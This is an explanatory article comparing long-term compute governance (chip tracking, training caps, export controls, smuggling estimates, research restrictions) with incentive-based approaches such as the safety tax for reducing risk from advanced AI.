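# Long-term compute governance and incentive-based approaches to AI risk compared

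## Two ways to keep dangerous AI from being built

Long-term compute governance and incentive-based regulation are two families of policy for reducing the risk from advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Anyone with both the means and a reason to build a dangerous AI system could do so, and a single builder may be enough to put everyone else at risk. Policy can reduce this risk by removing either the means or the reason.

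Governments can remove the means to build dangerous AI by restricting the computing power and technical knowledge it requires, for as long as the danger lasts. They can instead remove the reason to build it, using prices, liability, subsidies and research to make safe systems cheaper or easier to get, until few people want dangerous ones. Restrictions work less well when dangerous systems become cheap to build. Incentives leave those systems possible, so they may not stop somebody who wants one anyway.

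### Compute, training and weights

Today's leading AI models are neural networks, programs whose behaviour depends on a huge set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which the program processes large amounts of text, images or other data and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after each mistake to improve later answers. Researchers measure the size of a training run in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations the chips perform. They use "compute" to mean both processing power and the chips that supply it.

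The usual yardstick for AI chips is the H100, a data-centre chip from the US company Nvidia. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry, converts other chips into H100-equivalents by comparing how many 8-bit operations per second each is rated to perform. The H100 is rated at 1,979 trillion, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. At that speed, a training run of 10^26 FLOP would take one H100 about 1,600 years, or 6,500 of them three months. A real run takes longer because chips seldom reach their rated speed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes the first and most compute-intensive stage of training a leading model as taking weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

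Running a finished model is called inference, and running one copy takes far less compute than training. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) suggests that one copy of a frontier model may need only a few dozen chips. According to the paper, inference still uses most of the world's AI compute, but only because so many people use the models at once. Training a model happens once, and anyone who has the weights afterwards can skip it. Some developers release open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall such a model after release, and that users can remove its safeguards more easily. Thieves who copy a closed model's weights are in much the same position as people who download an open-weight model.

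Besides compute, developers need data, skilled people, and algorithms, meaning the design of the network and the method of training it. Better algorithms lower the compute needed for a given capability, which researchers call algorithmic progress. For example, the inventors of the transformer, the network design behind most current models, introduced a new idea in 2017 while using about as much data and compute as others already had. Still, developers have not used algorithmic progress to save compute. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute used for notable models doubled roughly every six months after 2010, because more compute kept producing more capable models.

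### Why chips are easier to govern than code

Compute governance means using control over chips and data centres to observe, steer or limit AI development. Sastry and colleagues argue for it on the grounds that compute is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and has a concentrated supply chain.

Large AI data centres are detectable because of their size. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws more than 25 megawatts, not counting cooling, and the largest data centres cover the area of several football fields, cost up to several billion dollars and need permits and a power allocation. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) puts worldwide power demand at over 10 gigawatts, about twice what New York City consumes. Finding a data centre is easier than learning what it is used for, though. Sastry and colleagues concede that an owner could put chips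 underground or inside another industrial site, and that most large data centres mix AI with ordinary computing, so an inspector would need the owner's records as well as satellite images.

Compute is excludable because a chip is a physical object with finite throughput. While one person uses its full capacity, nobody else can use it, and whoever holds the chip can disconnect everyone else. Exclusion is even easier when compute is rented. Lennart Heim, a lead author of the 2024 paper, welcomed the industry's move to cloud computing for this reason in *Lennart Heim on the compute governance era and what has to come after*, a podcast interview with Rob Wiblin. He argued that a cloud provider can cut off a dangerous customer at any moment, whereas a chip that has left the country is much harder to reach.

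Chips are also easy to count, and they have measurable specifications such as speed and memory. Even outsiders can roughly estimate who has them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* estimates the compute of five leading developers from power disclosures, financial filings and analysts' figures. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, out of roughly 20 million sold. About 16 million of those were in operation, assuming that a chip takes three months to get from sale to use. On this estimate, the chips in transit or awaiting installation roughly equalled everything the three companies had. Public figures are therefore enough to identify the largest users, but not to trace a particular batch of ten thousand chips.

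Several stages of the AI chip supply chain depend on one or a few companies. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, using lithography machines (which print the circuit patterns) that only the Dutch firm ASML produces. Sastry and colleagues put Nvidia's share of the design of data-centre GPUs, the most common type of AI chip, at over 90%. They warned that such facts could change, and Nvidia's share may be falling. Voronoi's *Ranked* gives Nvidia about 65.5% of the AI compute that five large suppliers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, with Google next. Part of the difference arises because the older figure covers only GPUs, which excludes Google's chips. Ownership of AI compute has meanwhile become more concentrated. According to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*, five US companies held 71% of tracked AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63%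 in early 2024.

Data and algorithms are different because once a paper or dataset is online, anyone can easily copy it, and taking down the original doesn't remove the copies. Sastry and colleagues rate each input to AI development, and the resulting trained model, as follows.

| Property | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectability | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
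| Excludability | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiability | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Supply chain concentration | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

These judgements come from researchers arguing for compute governance, and some are open to argument. The last column matters most for policy. In most industries regulators watch the product and its use, but a trained model is hard to find once copies circulate. Sastry and colleagues conclude that rules on deployment cannot be enough for the gravest risks, and that governments must also watch development, which can be detected through the chips it uses.

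### The safety tax

Incentive-based approaches depend on a different quantity, the safety tax, which is the extra cost or lost performance of a safe system compared with an equally capable unsafe one. Many writers call it the "alignment tax", where alignment means that a system tries to do what people intend. LessWrong's entry *Alignment Tax* explains that the cost may be developers' time, extra compute or weaker performance as well as money.

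The term *alignment tax* goes back to Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, who used it in a talk in San Francisco on 29 August 2019. Wiktionary's entry for the term lists no earlier use. Christiano described the tax as "that cost that I incur if I insist on alignment" and credited the idea to the AI writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. The reading list in the EA Forum's *Alignment tax* entry includes Yudkowsky's 2017 essay *Aligning an AGI adds significant development time*, where AGI means an AI with general, human-like abilities.

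Christiano used the term "alignment tax" fairly narrowly. *Current work in AI alignment* (2020), the published version of his talk, separates alignment from competence, since a system may try to do what people want and still do it badly. The researcher Rohin Shah, commenting on the summary slide in Christiano's *AI alignment landscape* (2019), noted that the slide applied the tax only to alignment. A government also has to consider the costs of reliability and safeguards against misuse, so "safety tax" is the better name for the total.

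The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unsafe version, to the point where making the system safe destroys all of its usefulness and the only choice is between an unsafe system and none. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, note that the tax may even be negative where only safe products sell. Their example is the driverless car, which few people would buy if it drove fast and crashed often. Where the tax is large, the danger is that it "incentivizes the use of models that are unaligned but more capable", as Ouyang and colleagues wrote in a 2022 paper on training language models.

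Christiano distinguished two responses to the alignment tax. One is for developers and governments to become willing to accept it, which subsidies and penalties can encourage. The other is for researchers to reduce it through technical safety research, either by making existing methods easier to align or by advancing methods that are already easy to align. Nearly every incentive-based proposal combines the two.

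### What has to stay true

Control over compute works as long as D, the compute needed to train a dangerous model with the best methods available at the time, is greater than H, the most compute that anyone can gather unobserved. Algorithmic progress lowers D. Cheaper chips and lapses in monitoring raise H, while better monitoring lowers it. Nobody knows D exactly, since the only sure way to find the smallest dangerous training run would be to carry it out, so a government has to guess and leave a margin.

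The inequality also assumes that the builder trains a model from scratch. Someone with stolen or published weights needs only enough compute for inference or a little further training, so long-term control usually comes with information control, or limits on the spread of research, training methods and weights. In the interview, Heim spoke of a compute governance "era", a temporary period that provides more time.

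Incentives work only if every actor able to build a dangerous model gains more from building a safe one. An actor that builds the unsafe version saves the safety tax, but expects some losses from fines, lawsuits, departing customers or a disaster that also hits the builder. Harm to everybody else doesn't reduce the actor's gain unless a law or contract makes it do so. Bengio and colleagues observe that AI developers currently bear only some of the potential losses from the risks they create.

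This condition is demanding because of the word "every". Persuading 95 firms out of 100 removes most of the problem when harms are modest and grow with the number of unsafe systems in use. But if a single system could cause the harm, any one of the other five firms could still cause it. These firms are residual actors, who still build or use unsafe systems after incentives have persuaded everyone else not to.

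Cheaper training makes both conditions harder to meet, because it lowers D and increases the number of actors whose preferences matter. When GPT-4 was OpenAI's leading model, Heim thought that fewer than 100 actors, and probably fewer than 30, were ordering more than a thousand chips for a couple of months. A regulator could identify that many actors and ask what each one wanted, but doing either would be impractical with a hundred thousand.

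### Racing, accident and misuse

Whether an actor responds to control or to incentives depends a good deal on how the danger arises. One source is competition, since a developer may understand the risk and still cut safety work because a rival might get there first. Bengio and colleagues use the term "race to the bottom" for competition that drives firms to reduce their precautions step by step. In Jensen and colleagues' formal model, each developer divides its compute between safety and performance, and only one wins the prize, but a disaster harms them all. Such developers tend to be large companies with visible data centres, paying customers and assets that a court can seize, so officials can influence them through either control or incentives. They may even welcome a limit that binds all competing developers at once, since it lets each of them slow down without falling behind.

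Accidental loss of control is different because the developer wants a safe system and believes it has one. Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as AI systems operating outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. Incentives can fund more testing and make a careless firm more careful, but they cannot steer buyers towards the safe product when nobody can tell which product is safe. Overconfidence makes this worse, because in the model of Jensen and colleagues, developers who believe that safety costs little see less need to invest in it. A compute cap works without anyone having to judge whether a particular system is safe, but it also stops large systems that would have been safe. Customers' choices may also come too late to prevent harm. Sastry and colleagues warn that a model could do serious damage while its developer is still using it internally.

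A model that refuses to help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon is useless to someone who wants that help, so malicious users face the maximum safety tax, however small it is for everyone else. Incentives therefore affect these users mostly through their suppliers, by giving developers reasons not to build or publish models without safeguards. Compute governance affects them at the training stage, where few criminals could assemble the chips, but it is much less effective once usable weights are in circulation. Both approaches have more difficulty with a hostile state that has its own data centres.

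The evidence is stronger for some of these dangers than for others. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) concludes that criminal misuse already causes real harm, while the conditions that could trigger a catastrophic loss of control remain poorly understood. Bengio and colleagues likewise report that criminal groups and state-linked attackers actively use AI in their operations. Heim expected malicious users to remain a small minority, much as most people who could buy a gun don't want to shoot anyone, and hoped that defenders with better AI could deal with that minority.

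The three sources can also make one another worse. A company in a race may cut spending on security and have its model's weights stolen, giving a criminal a model they could never have trained alone.

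## Tracking, capping and verifying computing power

A government that wants to stop anyone from secretly gathering enough compute for a dangerous training run has to know where the chips are, limit what their owners do with them, and enforce those limits. No country has a complete system of this kind. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes what one might look like and includes proposed wording for a treaty.

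They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a US nonprofit, and believe that AI much smarter than humans could cause human extinction. Their treaty would therefore halt progress towards such AI, possibly for decades. The United States and China would lead it through an Executive Council on which each would have a veto, and a technical body would run the tracking and inspections. They concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist, and describe many of their numbers as guesses.

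### Finding and gathering the chips

Tracking begins at the factory. Scher and colleagues think only two or three plants support the TSMC process used to make most AI chips. Two or three companies dominate the supply of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. Inspectors would follow each chip through manufacture, testing, packaging, server assembly, sale and delivery to a declared data centre. A plant that inspectors could not monitor would have to stop making AI chips.

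Members of the treaty could normally sell chips to one another, but not to outsiders. The rules would be stricter for the machines that make chips, and even members could buy them only if the whole Executive Council agreed. This is because a country that left the treaty could use the chips it had already bought for a few years, but could use the machines to go on producing chips for much longer.

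None of this covers the millions of chips already sold. Scher and colleagues argue that these need to be tracked down even though new chips will soon outnumber them, because the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips rather than their share of the total. Their treaty gives each member 120 days to find every cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s and bring it into a declared facility. Chips count as one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or share a connection faster than 25 gigabits per second, which exceeds ordinary internet speeds.

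Each government would then keep a register of its clusters, with locations, chip types and serial numbers where available, and update it every 90 days. Moving chips would require 14 days' notice and the technical body's approval. A broken chip would count as working until inspectors certified its destruction, so that nobody could report working chips as broken and keep them.

Large data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. The limit would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

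Small clusters are hard to find. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence services can probably locate data centres with around 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about 1,000, and expect anything under 100 to be quite difficult. Below that size, a government would have to rely on sales records, compulsory reporting, interviews with technicians and ordinary police work. These methods may work well for a government looking for its citizens' chips, but they are little help to other countries if the government is hiding chips of its own.

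### Capping training runs

Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. They propose limiting compute instead, because it can be measured.

| Training run | Rule in the draft treaty | Time needed on 16 H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval | Up to about a week |
| 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring | A week to two years |
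| Over 10^24 FLOP | Banned | Over two years |
| Over 10^23 FLOP of further training on an existing model | Banned | Over ten weeks |

The treaty limits unmonitored clusters to 16 H100s because someone with a cluster that size would need two years to train a banned model from scratch. The protection is weaker for existing models, because the same person could start from a powerful open-weight model and pass the limit on further training in about ten weeks. These times assume that the chips do 8-bit arithmetic at half their rated speed, which the paper calls realistic but optimistic.

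The cap is well below what developers already use. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10^24. The treaty would therefore stop frontier training, but people could still use existing models. Scher and colleagues chose a low cap partly to leave a margin for error and partly to allow for algorithmic progress, which they would also slow by restricting research.

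Developers could still train models between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, under close supervision. They would have to show the technical body all their code and data, and use only techniques on an approved list. US and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing. The technical body could ask for copies of the model during training and pause the run if the model showed worrying abilities. It could also make exceptions, even above the cap, for things like self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing.

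### Checking what the chips are doing

A register shows that the chips are in the building, but inspectors also need to know whether the owner is using them to train a new model or to run an existing one. One method is to connect the chips with slow network cables, which would let them run models but make large-scale training impractical. This would work because, with the algorithms of 2025, chips that train a model together must exchange far more data than chips that run one.

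Inspectors could also measure power, heat and network traffic, or install cameras. Operators would declare what they had run, and the technical body could rerun the work to check the declaration. If no combination of methods gave enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

Chips might eventually report their own use securely. Scher and colleagues say that today's chips probably have security flaws their owners could exploit. They cite a 2024 estimate by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers that developing mechanisms able to resist a capable state that feared being caught would take two to five years. They knew of no significant progress in the year or so after that estimate, so the treaty begins with people on site.

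The draft allows more limited physical access to sensitive facilities, such as military and intelligence data centres, because few governments would accept foreign inspectors there. But these are also natural places to hide a project.

It is also much harder to check that nobody is using an existing model for something dangerous, such as research towards a more powerful one. Scher and colleagues judged in August 2025 that existing models were not obviously capable enough for this to matter much. Models have improved a great deal since then. They also warned that the longer governments waited, the more they would have to monitor inference as well as training.

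### Compliance between rivals

The United States and China would not trust each other to comply, so under the treaty each would keep using its own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence, and would promise not to obstruct the other's. The technical body would share everything it learned with both countries. Members would also protect whistleblowers and offer them and their families asylum, since an engineer on a secret project may be the only person willing and able to reveal it.

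If there is credible evidence of a violation, a member could request a challenge inspection of the suspected site. The government concerned would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Executive Council's decision, up to 20 times a year.

The weak point is that an inspection needs the consent of every Council member. The initial members are the United States and China, so each could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues took as their model, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council votes to stop it. An American or Chinese veto would look suspicious, but the other side would still lack the evidence it wanted.

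Punishment has the same problem. The Council can impose extra monitoring, make a country give up hardware or call for sanctions, but only by consensus. This could work against a smaller country that the two powers both want to stop. Either power could block action against itself, which would leave what the draft calls "protective actions". Any member can take these on its own, and they include cyber sabotage, seizing chips and military strikes on data centres. The draft treats them as a last resort, to follow sanctions where time allows, and requires a public statement of their purpose and the conditions for ending them. The threat might deter cheating, but a strike on a nuclear-armed state could start a war.

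### Reporting rules and export controls

Existing laws do far less. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks and then test the model, reduce serious risks, protect the model against theft and report serious incidents. The Commission can fine developers who don't comply.

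This is a reporting threshold, an amount of compute above which a developer has duties but may still train. A run just large enough to trigger these duties in Europe would use ten times the compute the draft treaty allows. The EU relies mainly on developers to report their own training, and it keeps no register of chips that would reveal a developer who failed to report. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, set a higher threshold of 10^26 FLOP.

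US export controls restrict the chips themselves, but only for certain buyers. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) traces the history of these controls. The United States put the Chinese company Huawei on a trade blacklist in 2019, restricted advanced chips in general in October 2022 and tightened the rules a year later. Nvidia then designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply, and sold China almost $18 billion worth before the US government began requiring a licence in April 2025. The US government lifted that restriction in July, but China then limited H20 imports.

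The US government later decided to allow sales of the H200, a stronger chip. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, conclude that this helps Chinese firms train frontier models in the short term but does little to weaken China's effort to replace American chips with its own.

Export controls are meant to preserve an American lead, so they don't limit what companies in the United States may train. They also apply mainly to moving the hardware. According to Epoch AI, Chinese customers may generally rent the same chips in data centres abroad, subject to some restrictions on users and uses. This gap is a serious problem for keeping compute from Chinese developers, but it matters little for keeping track of chips, since a cloud provider can cut off a customer.

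### What a location check can show

The US government has few ways of knowing where an AI chip goes after it leaves the factory. *Tracking AI Chips*, a 2026 report by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), examines the options for tracking chips. In *Should We Track AI Chips?*, Tavenner (2026) interviewed Feldgoise about the findings. A chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling. Most AI chips are also made outside the United States, where American police cannot easily intervene.

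The CSET researchers compared physical inspections, inspections by mail, inspections by video, inventory software and geolocation. They asked whether each method was verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and ping-based location verification, a form of geolocation, met all four criteria, because the other methods were not secure enough.

Ping-based verification relies on the speed of light. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip answers with a secret key that identifies it, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so an answer that arrives after one millisecond must have come from within 100 kilometres. The owner can delay the answer to make the chip seem further away, but cannot make the signal travel faster. Several servers in different places can narrow down the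 location.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, an earlier paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), also favoured this approach because it is harder to fake than GPS, although much less precise. CSET puts the approach's accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to tell whether a chip is in Malaysia or China, but not which building it is in.

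The CSET researchers simulated more than 10 million scenarios, and physical inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than pings did. Feldgoise still recommends inspections as a supplement, especially to follow up suspicious results. A chip that stops responding to pings may be in China, broken or switched off, and someone has to check in person to find out which.

Even a perfect location check would not show who is using the chip or why. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* gives the example of a chip in Singapore, which might run cloud services for an American company or belong to a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. For this reason, Avellar, in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, treats a chip's location, its user and its use as separate things to verify. Location checks can therefore help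 enforce export controls, but a cap on training also needs the on-site checks described above.

Feldgoise claims only modest benefits for location checks, even for export controls. They would give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in the US Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory for exported AI chips. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a version in March 2026 (quoted in Rehman, 2026, *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*). That version gives the Commerce Department one year after enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether somebody has diverted a chip. The original bill allowed 180 days.

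Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) lists inspections and company attestations as mechanisms that could be used instead of a ping, though an attestation's reliability depends on the company that makes it. Rehman, who disclaims legal expertise, points out that the bill asks for "periodic" inspections without requiring them to be unannounced, so a smuggler could prepare for them. Stronger mechanisms could take much longer, because Commerce would have two years to assess them and another two to decide whether to require them. If the bill became law in December 2026, they might not arrive until late 2030.

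The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's own staff had privately reacted with "yeah, of course we can do this", though they never put it in writing. Nvidia's later actions fit Foster's account. Voltgrid News reported that by the end of November the company had a tracking tool covering 100,000 GPUs and planned location checks for foreign cloud companies, with no start date for the checks.

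Supporters tried to attach the bill to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported the move in July, along with two other measures on chip exports. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed the package on 3 December (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

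Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, reported on 8 December that the defence bill released that day includes new requirements for businesses to track their chips. The House had yet to vote on it. The bill would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports and press allies to sell China less chipmaking equipment. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100, to China for 18 months. He added that it would require the Commerce Department to license remote access to AI chips, which would narrow the gap in controls on rented compute.

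### How many chips get through

In May 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion" and pointed out that one of the company's systems weighed nearly two tonnes. But on 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," as quoted in *The question Nvidia was built not to ask* (2026). He described the supply chain as "complicated and vast", with "sources of leakages" along the way. The admission is somewhat credible because Nvidia has little to gain from it, but Huang did not indicate the scale of the smuggling.

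Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of China's AI compute and about 3% of the world's. Its 90% confidence interval runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million. At the top of the range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

Epoch AI estimated how many chips have been smuggled into China by looking separately at chips leaving the legal supply chain and chips reaching Chinese buyers. For the first estimate, it added up allegations from indictments and news reports, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine-tenths of this total. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips through a front company. The other concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at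 least 136,000 GPUs, of which Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Nobody has shown that the missing 50,000 went to China.

Epoch AI discounted the allegations for possible errors, then scaled them up to account for undetected smuggling. Partly by analogy with tax evasion and corporate fraud, it guessed that about a quarter of smuggling is detected, so it counted each confirmed chip as about four. The true share could be from 10% to 80% (a footnote gives 60% as the upper end). The resulting median estimate was 530,000.

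To estimate arrivals, Epoch AI multiplied the number of sellers in China by the number of chips each might sell. Selling these chips is legal inside China, so sellers advertise, and journalists had found between 70 and 100 of them in 2024. The number of chips each seller handles is much less certain, ranging from roughly 200 to 12,000 a year. After allowing for buyers who arrange their own imports, Epoch AI reached a median estimate of 700,000.

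The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but they are not fully independent because some of the same cases appear in both. Averaging them also narrows the final range, perhaps by more than the evidence justifies. Outside estimates also overlap with Epoch AI's. The newsletter ChinaTalk, for instance, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents, but it built on an earlier model from the Center for a New American Security that also inspired Epoch AI's estimate of sales in China. The firmest conclusion is that smuggling is large, but estimates of its exact size depend mostly on a detection rate that nobody has measured.

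Policy also affects smuggling. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2025 is three times its figure for 2024, and the Financial Times reported that more than $1 billion in chips was smuggled during the few months when H20 sales needed a licence. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) found that restricted chips were still reaching China in September 2026 through routes including universities and Southeast Asian intermediaries.

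China's own factories are far from filling the gap. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. Huawei also allegedly obtained more than two million chips from TSMC through front companies, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Huawei is not China's only chipmaker, and a one-year forecast is not directly comparable with a total built up over several years. Still, the two estimates are consistent. Leakage is large by China's standards, and smuggled chips are so valuable there because the country makes relatively few of its own. Production is concentrated enough that governments with influence over Nvidia and TSMC can still decide where most new compute goes.

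Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) warns against treating the present concentration as permanent, and argues that "any single point of control will be circumvented". That is a reason to combine controls, but the concentration still has some use. An export control can achieve much of its purpose even if some chips get through, because each chip that China fails to get helps preserve the American lead.

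Smuggling is a much bigger problem for a cap on training. At the speeds that Scher and colleagues assume, 1% of the smuggled compute, or about 6,600 H100-equivalents working together, could pass their 10^24 limit in under two days. A data centre that size would also be smaller than those they think intelligence services can probably find.

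## Restricting research, algorithms and model weights

Hidden chips become more dangerous as training methods improve. Under the draft treaty, someone with an undeclared cluster of 16 H100s would need two years to reach the limit of 10^24 FLOP. If a researcher published a method that cut the compute needed for a given capability tenfold, the same cluster could produce an equally capable model in about ten weeks. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to find even smaller clusters.

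For this reason, Scher and colleagues combine their cap on training with restrictions on research. The compute needed for a given capability has fallen about threefold each year, and if that continued, home computers would eventually be powerful enough to build dangerous AI. They doubt that governments could monitor home computers, and think it would be wrong to try. Progress can also come in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years of ordinary progress. Another such jump might come with little warning, and a completely different way of building AI might need so little compute that a cap would hardly matter.

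### How much compute researchers need

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, so a cap on compute might also slow the algorithmic progress that could undermine the cap. To find out how much, Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, listed 36 innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3. All of them concern pre-training, the first and most compute-intensive stage of training. Barnett, who also helped write the draft treaty, chose these models because they were among the best open models when they were released and their developers had described the training in detail.

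For each innovation, Barnett added up the compute used to train every model in the original paper, including those trained only for comparison, and recorded the combined speed of the chips. The examples below convert that speed into H100s, counting each as 1,000 trillion operations per second, roughly its 16-bit speed.

| Innovation | What it does | Compute for all experiments | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
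| Transformer (2017) | Provides the network design behind most current models | 4 × 10^19 FLOP | Under 0.1 H100s |
| ZeRO (2019) | Saves memory when many chips train one model | Negligible | About 50 H100s |
| FlashAttention (2022) | Speeds up a common calculation by fitting it to the chip's design | 6 × 10^20 FLOP | About 2.5 H100s |
| DeepSeekMoE (2024) | Uses only part of the network for each piece of text | 1.2 × 10^23 FLOP | Not available |
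| Multi-token prediction (2024) | Trains a model to predict several pieces of text at once | 3.9 × 10^23 FLOP | Not available |

Capping total compute at the amount used to train GPT-2, a 2019 OpenAI model, would still have allowed about half of the innovations, as would capping hardware at 8 H100s. Nine innovations used almost no compute, mostly because they carry out the same mathematics more efficiently, which a researcher can check without training a whole model. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware, because methods for spreading work over many chips can only be tested on many chips.

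The draft treaty's compute limits would have been even less of an obstacle. In Barnett's table, the experiments for 24 of the 36 innovations used less in total than the treaty's reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, and none reached the 10^24 FLOP at which it bans training. Barnett concludes that compute caps alone are unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. US export controls are also unlikely to slow it in rival countries, which probably have enough chips for this research already.

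The sample has some large gaps. It covers only experiments reported in successful papers, so researchers must have used more compute than Barnett counted. They may have needed less, though, because people with plenty of chips have little reason to use them sparingly. The sample also leaves out the closed models of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and everything developers do to a model after pre-training. Hardware figures are missing for 13 of the 36 innovations. The count gives small and large improvements equal weight, so the half that a cap would have allowed could be much more or much less than half of the progress.

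Inventing a method can also take much less compute than showing that it works at full scale. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, Scher (2026) cites industry researchers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments and then fail in large ones. He also cites a 2025 study by Gundlach and colleagues, who found that the benefit of several of the most important innovations depends on the scale of training. A hidden group with 8 H100s might therefore have many ideas without knowing which ones would work at scale.

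A compute cap might slow future research more than it would have slowed past research. Barnett found that, among innovations that used more than negligible compute, the compute used grew about 2.5-fold a year, while computing performance per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold. If the trend continued, the median innovation in 2028 would take about 1,000 H100s and 10^24 FLOP. A cap at that level could slow research even though it would be 10 to 100 times below the compute developers used for frontier models in 2025. But researchers may be using more chips because they have them, and a cap would encourage them to look for ideas that need fewer.

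### Banning research and watching researchers

The draft treaty would restrict research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, allows training outside monitored data centres, or improves AI chips or how they are made. Better chips would make a data centre easier to hide, because it would use less electricity for the same work. The treaty's technical body would ban some of this research and allow the rest under monitoring. Members could not fund, teach, publish or host banned work, and each would have to punish people who did it. Research on particular uses, such as drug discovery or climate modelling, would stay legal.

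The line between a particular use and general capability would be hard to draw. Researchers often cannot predict what their results will lead to. The inventors of the transformer, for instance, tested it mainly on translation. Scher and colleagues would let the technical body revise the definitions as the field changed. This would keep the definitions up to date but could leave scientists unsure whether a long project would still be legal when they finished it.

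A ban would deter many people even without much monitoring. *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, an essay accompanying the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, proposes making it illegal to publish certain AI research without an export licence. It acknowledges that bans "wouldn't stop everyone", but argues that most scientists would obey and that the others would have to work without funding or law-abiding colleagues. Scientists have sometimes restrained themselves. At the 1975 Asilomar conference, for example, biologists agreed not to carry out certain experiments with recombinant DNA. The essay argues that AI researchers are unlikely to do the same without legal pressure.

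Scher guesses that a ban would reduce the effort going into frontier AI research to 1–10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Even a tenth of the present effort could achieve a lot over the decades the treaty might have to last.

Governments could also keep track of researchers, as long as few people can do the work. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps only hundreds are critical to progress. About 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI. Under the treaty, US and Chinese officials would interview people who had worked on restricted topics and monitor where they were employed. Governments could also pay them to do other work, as an international centre founded in 1994 did with Soviet nuclear scientists.

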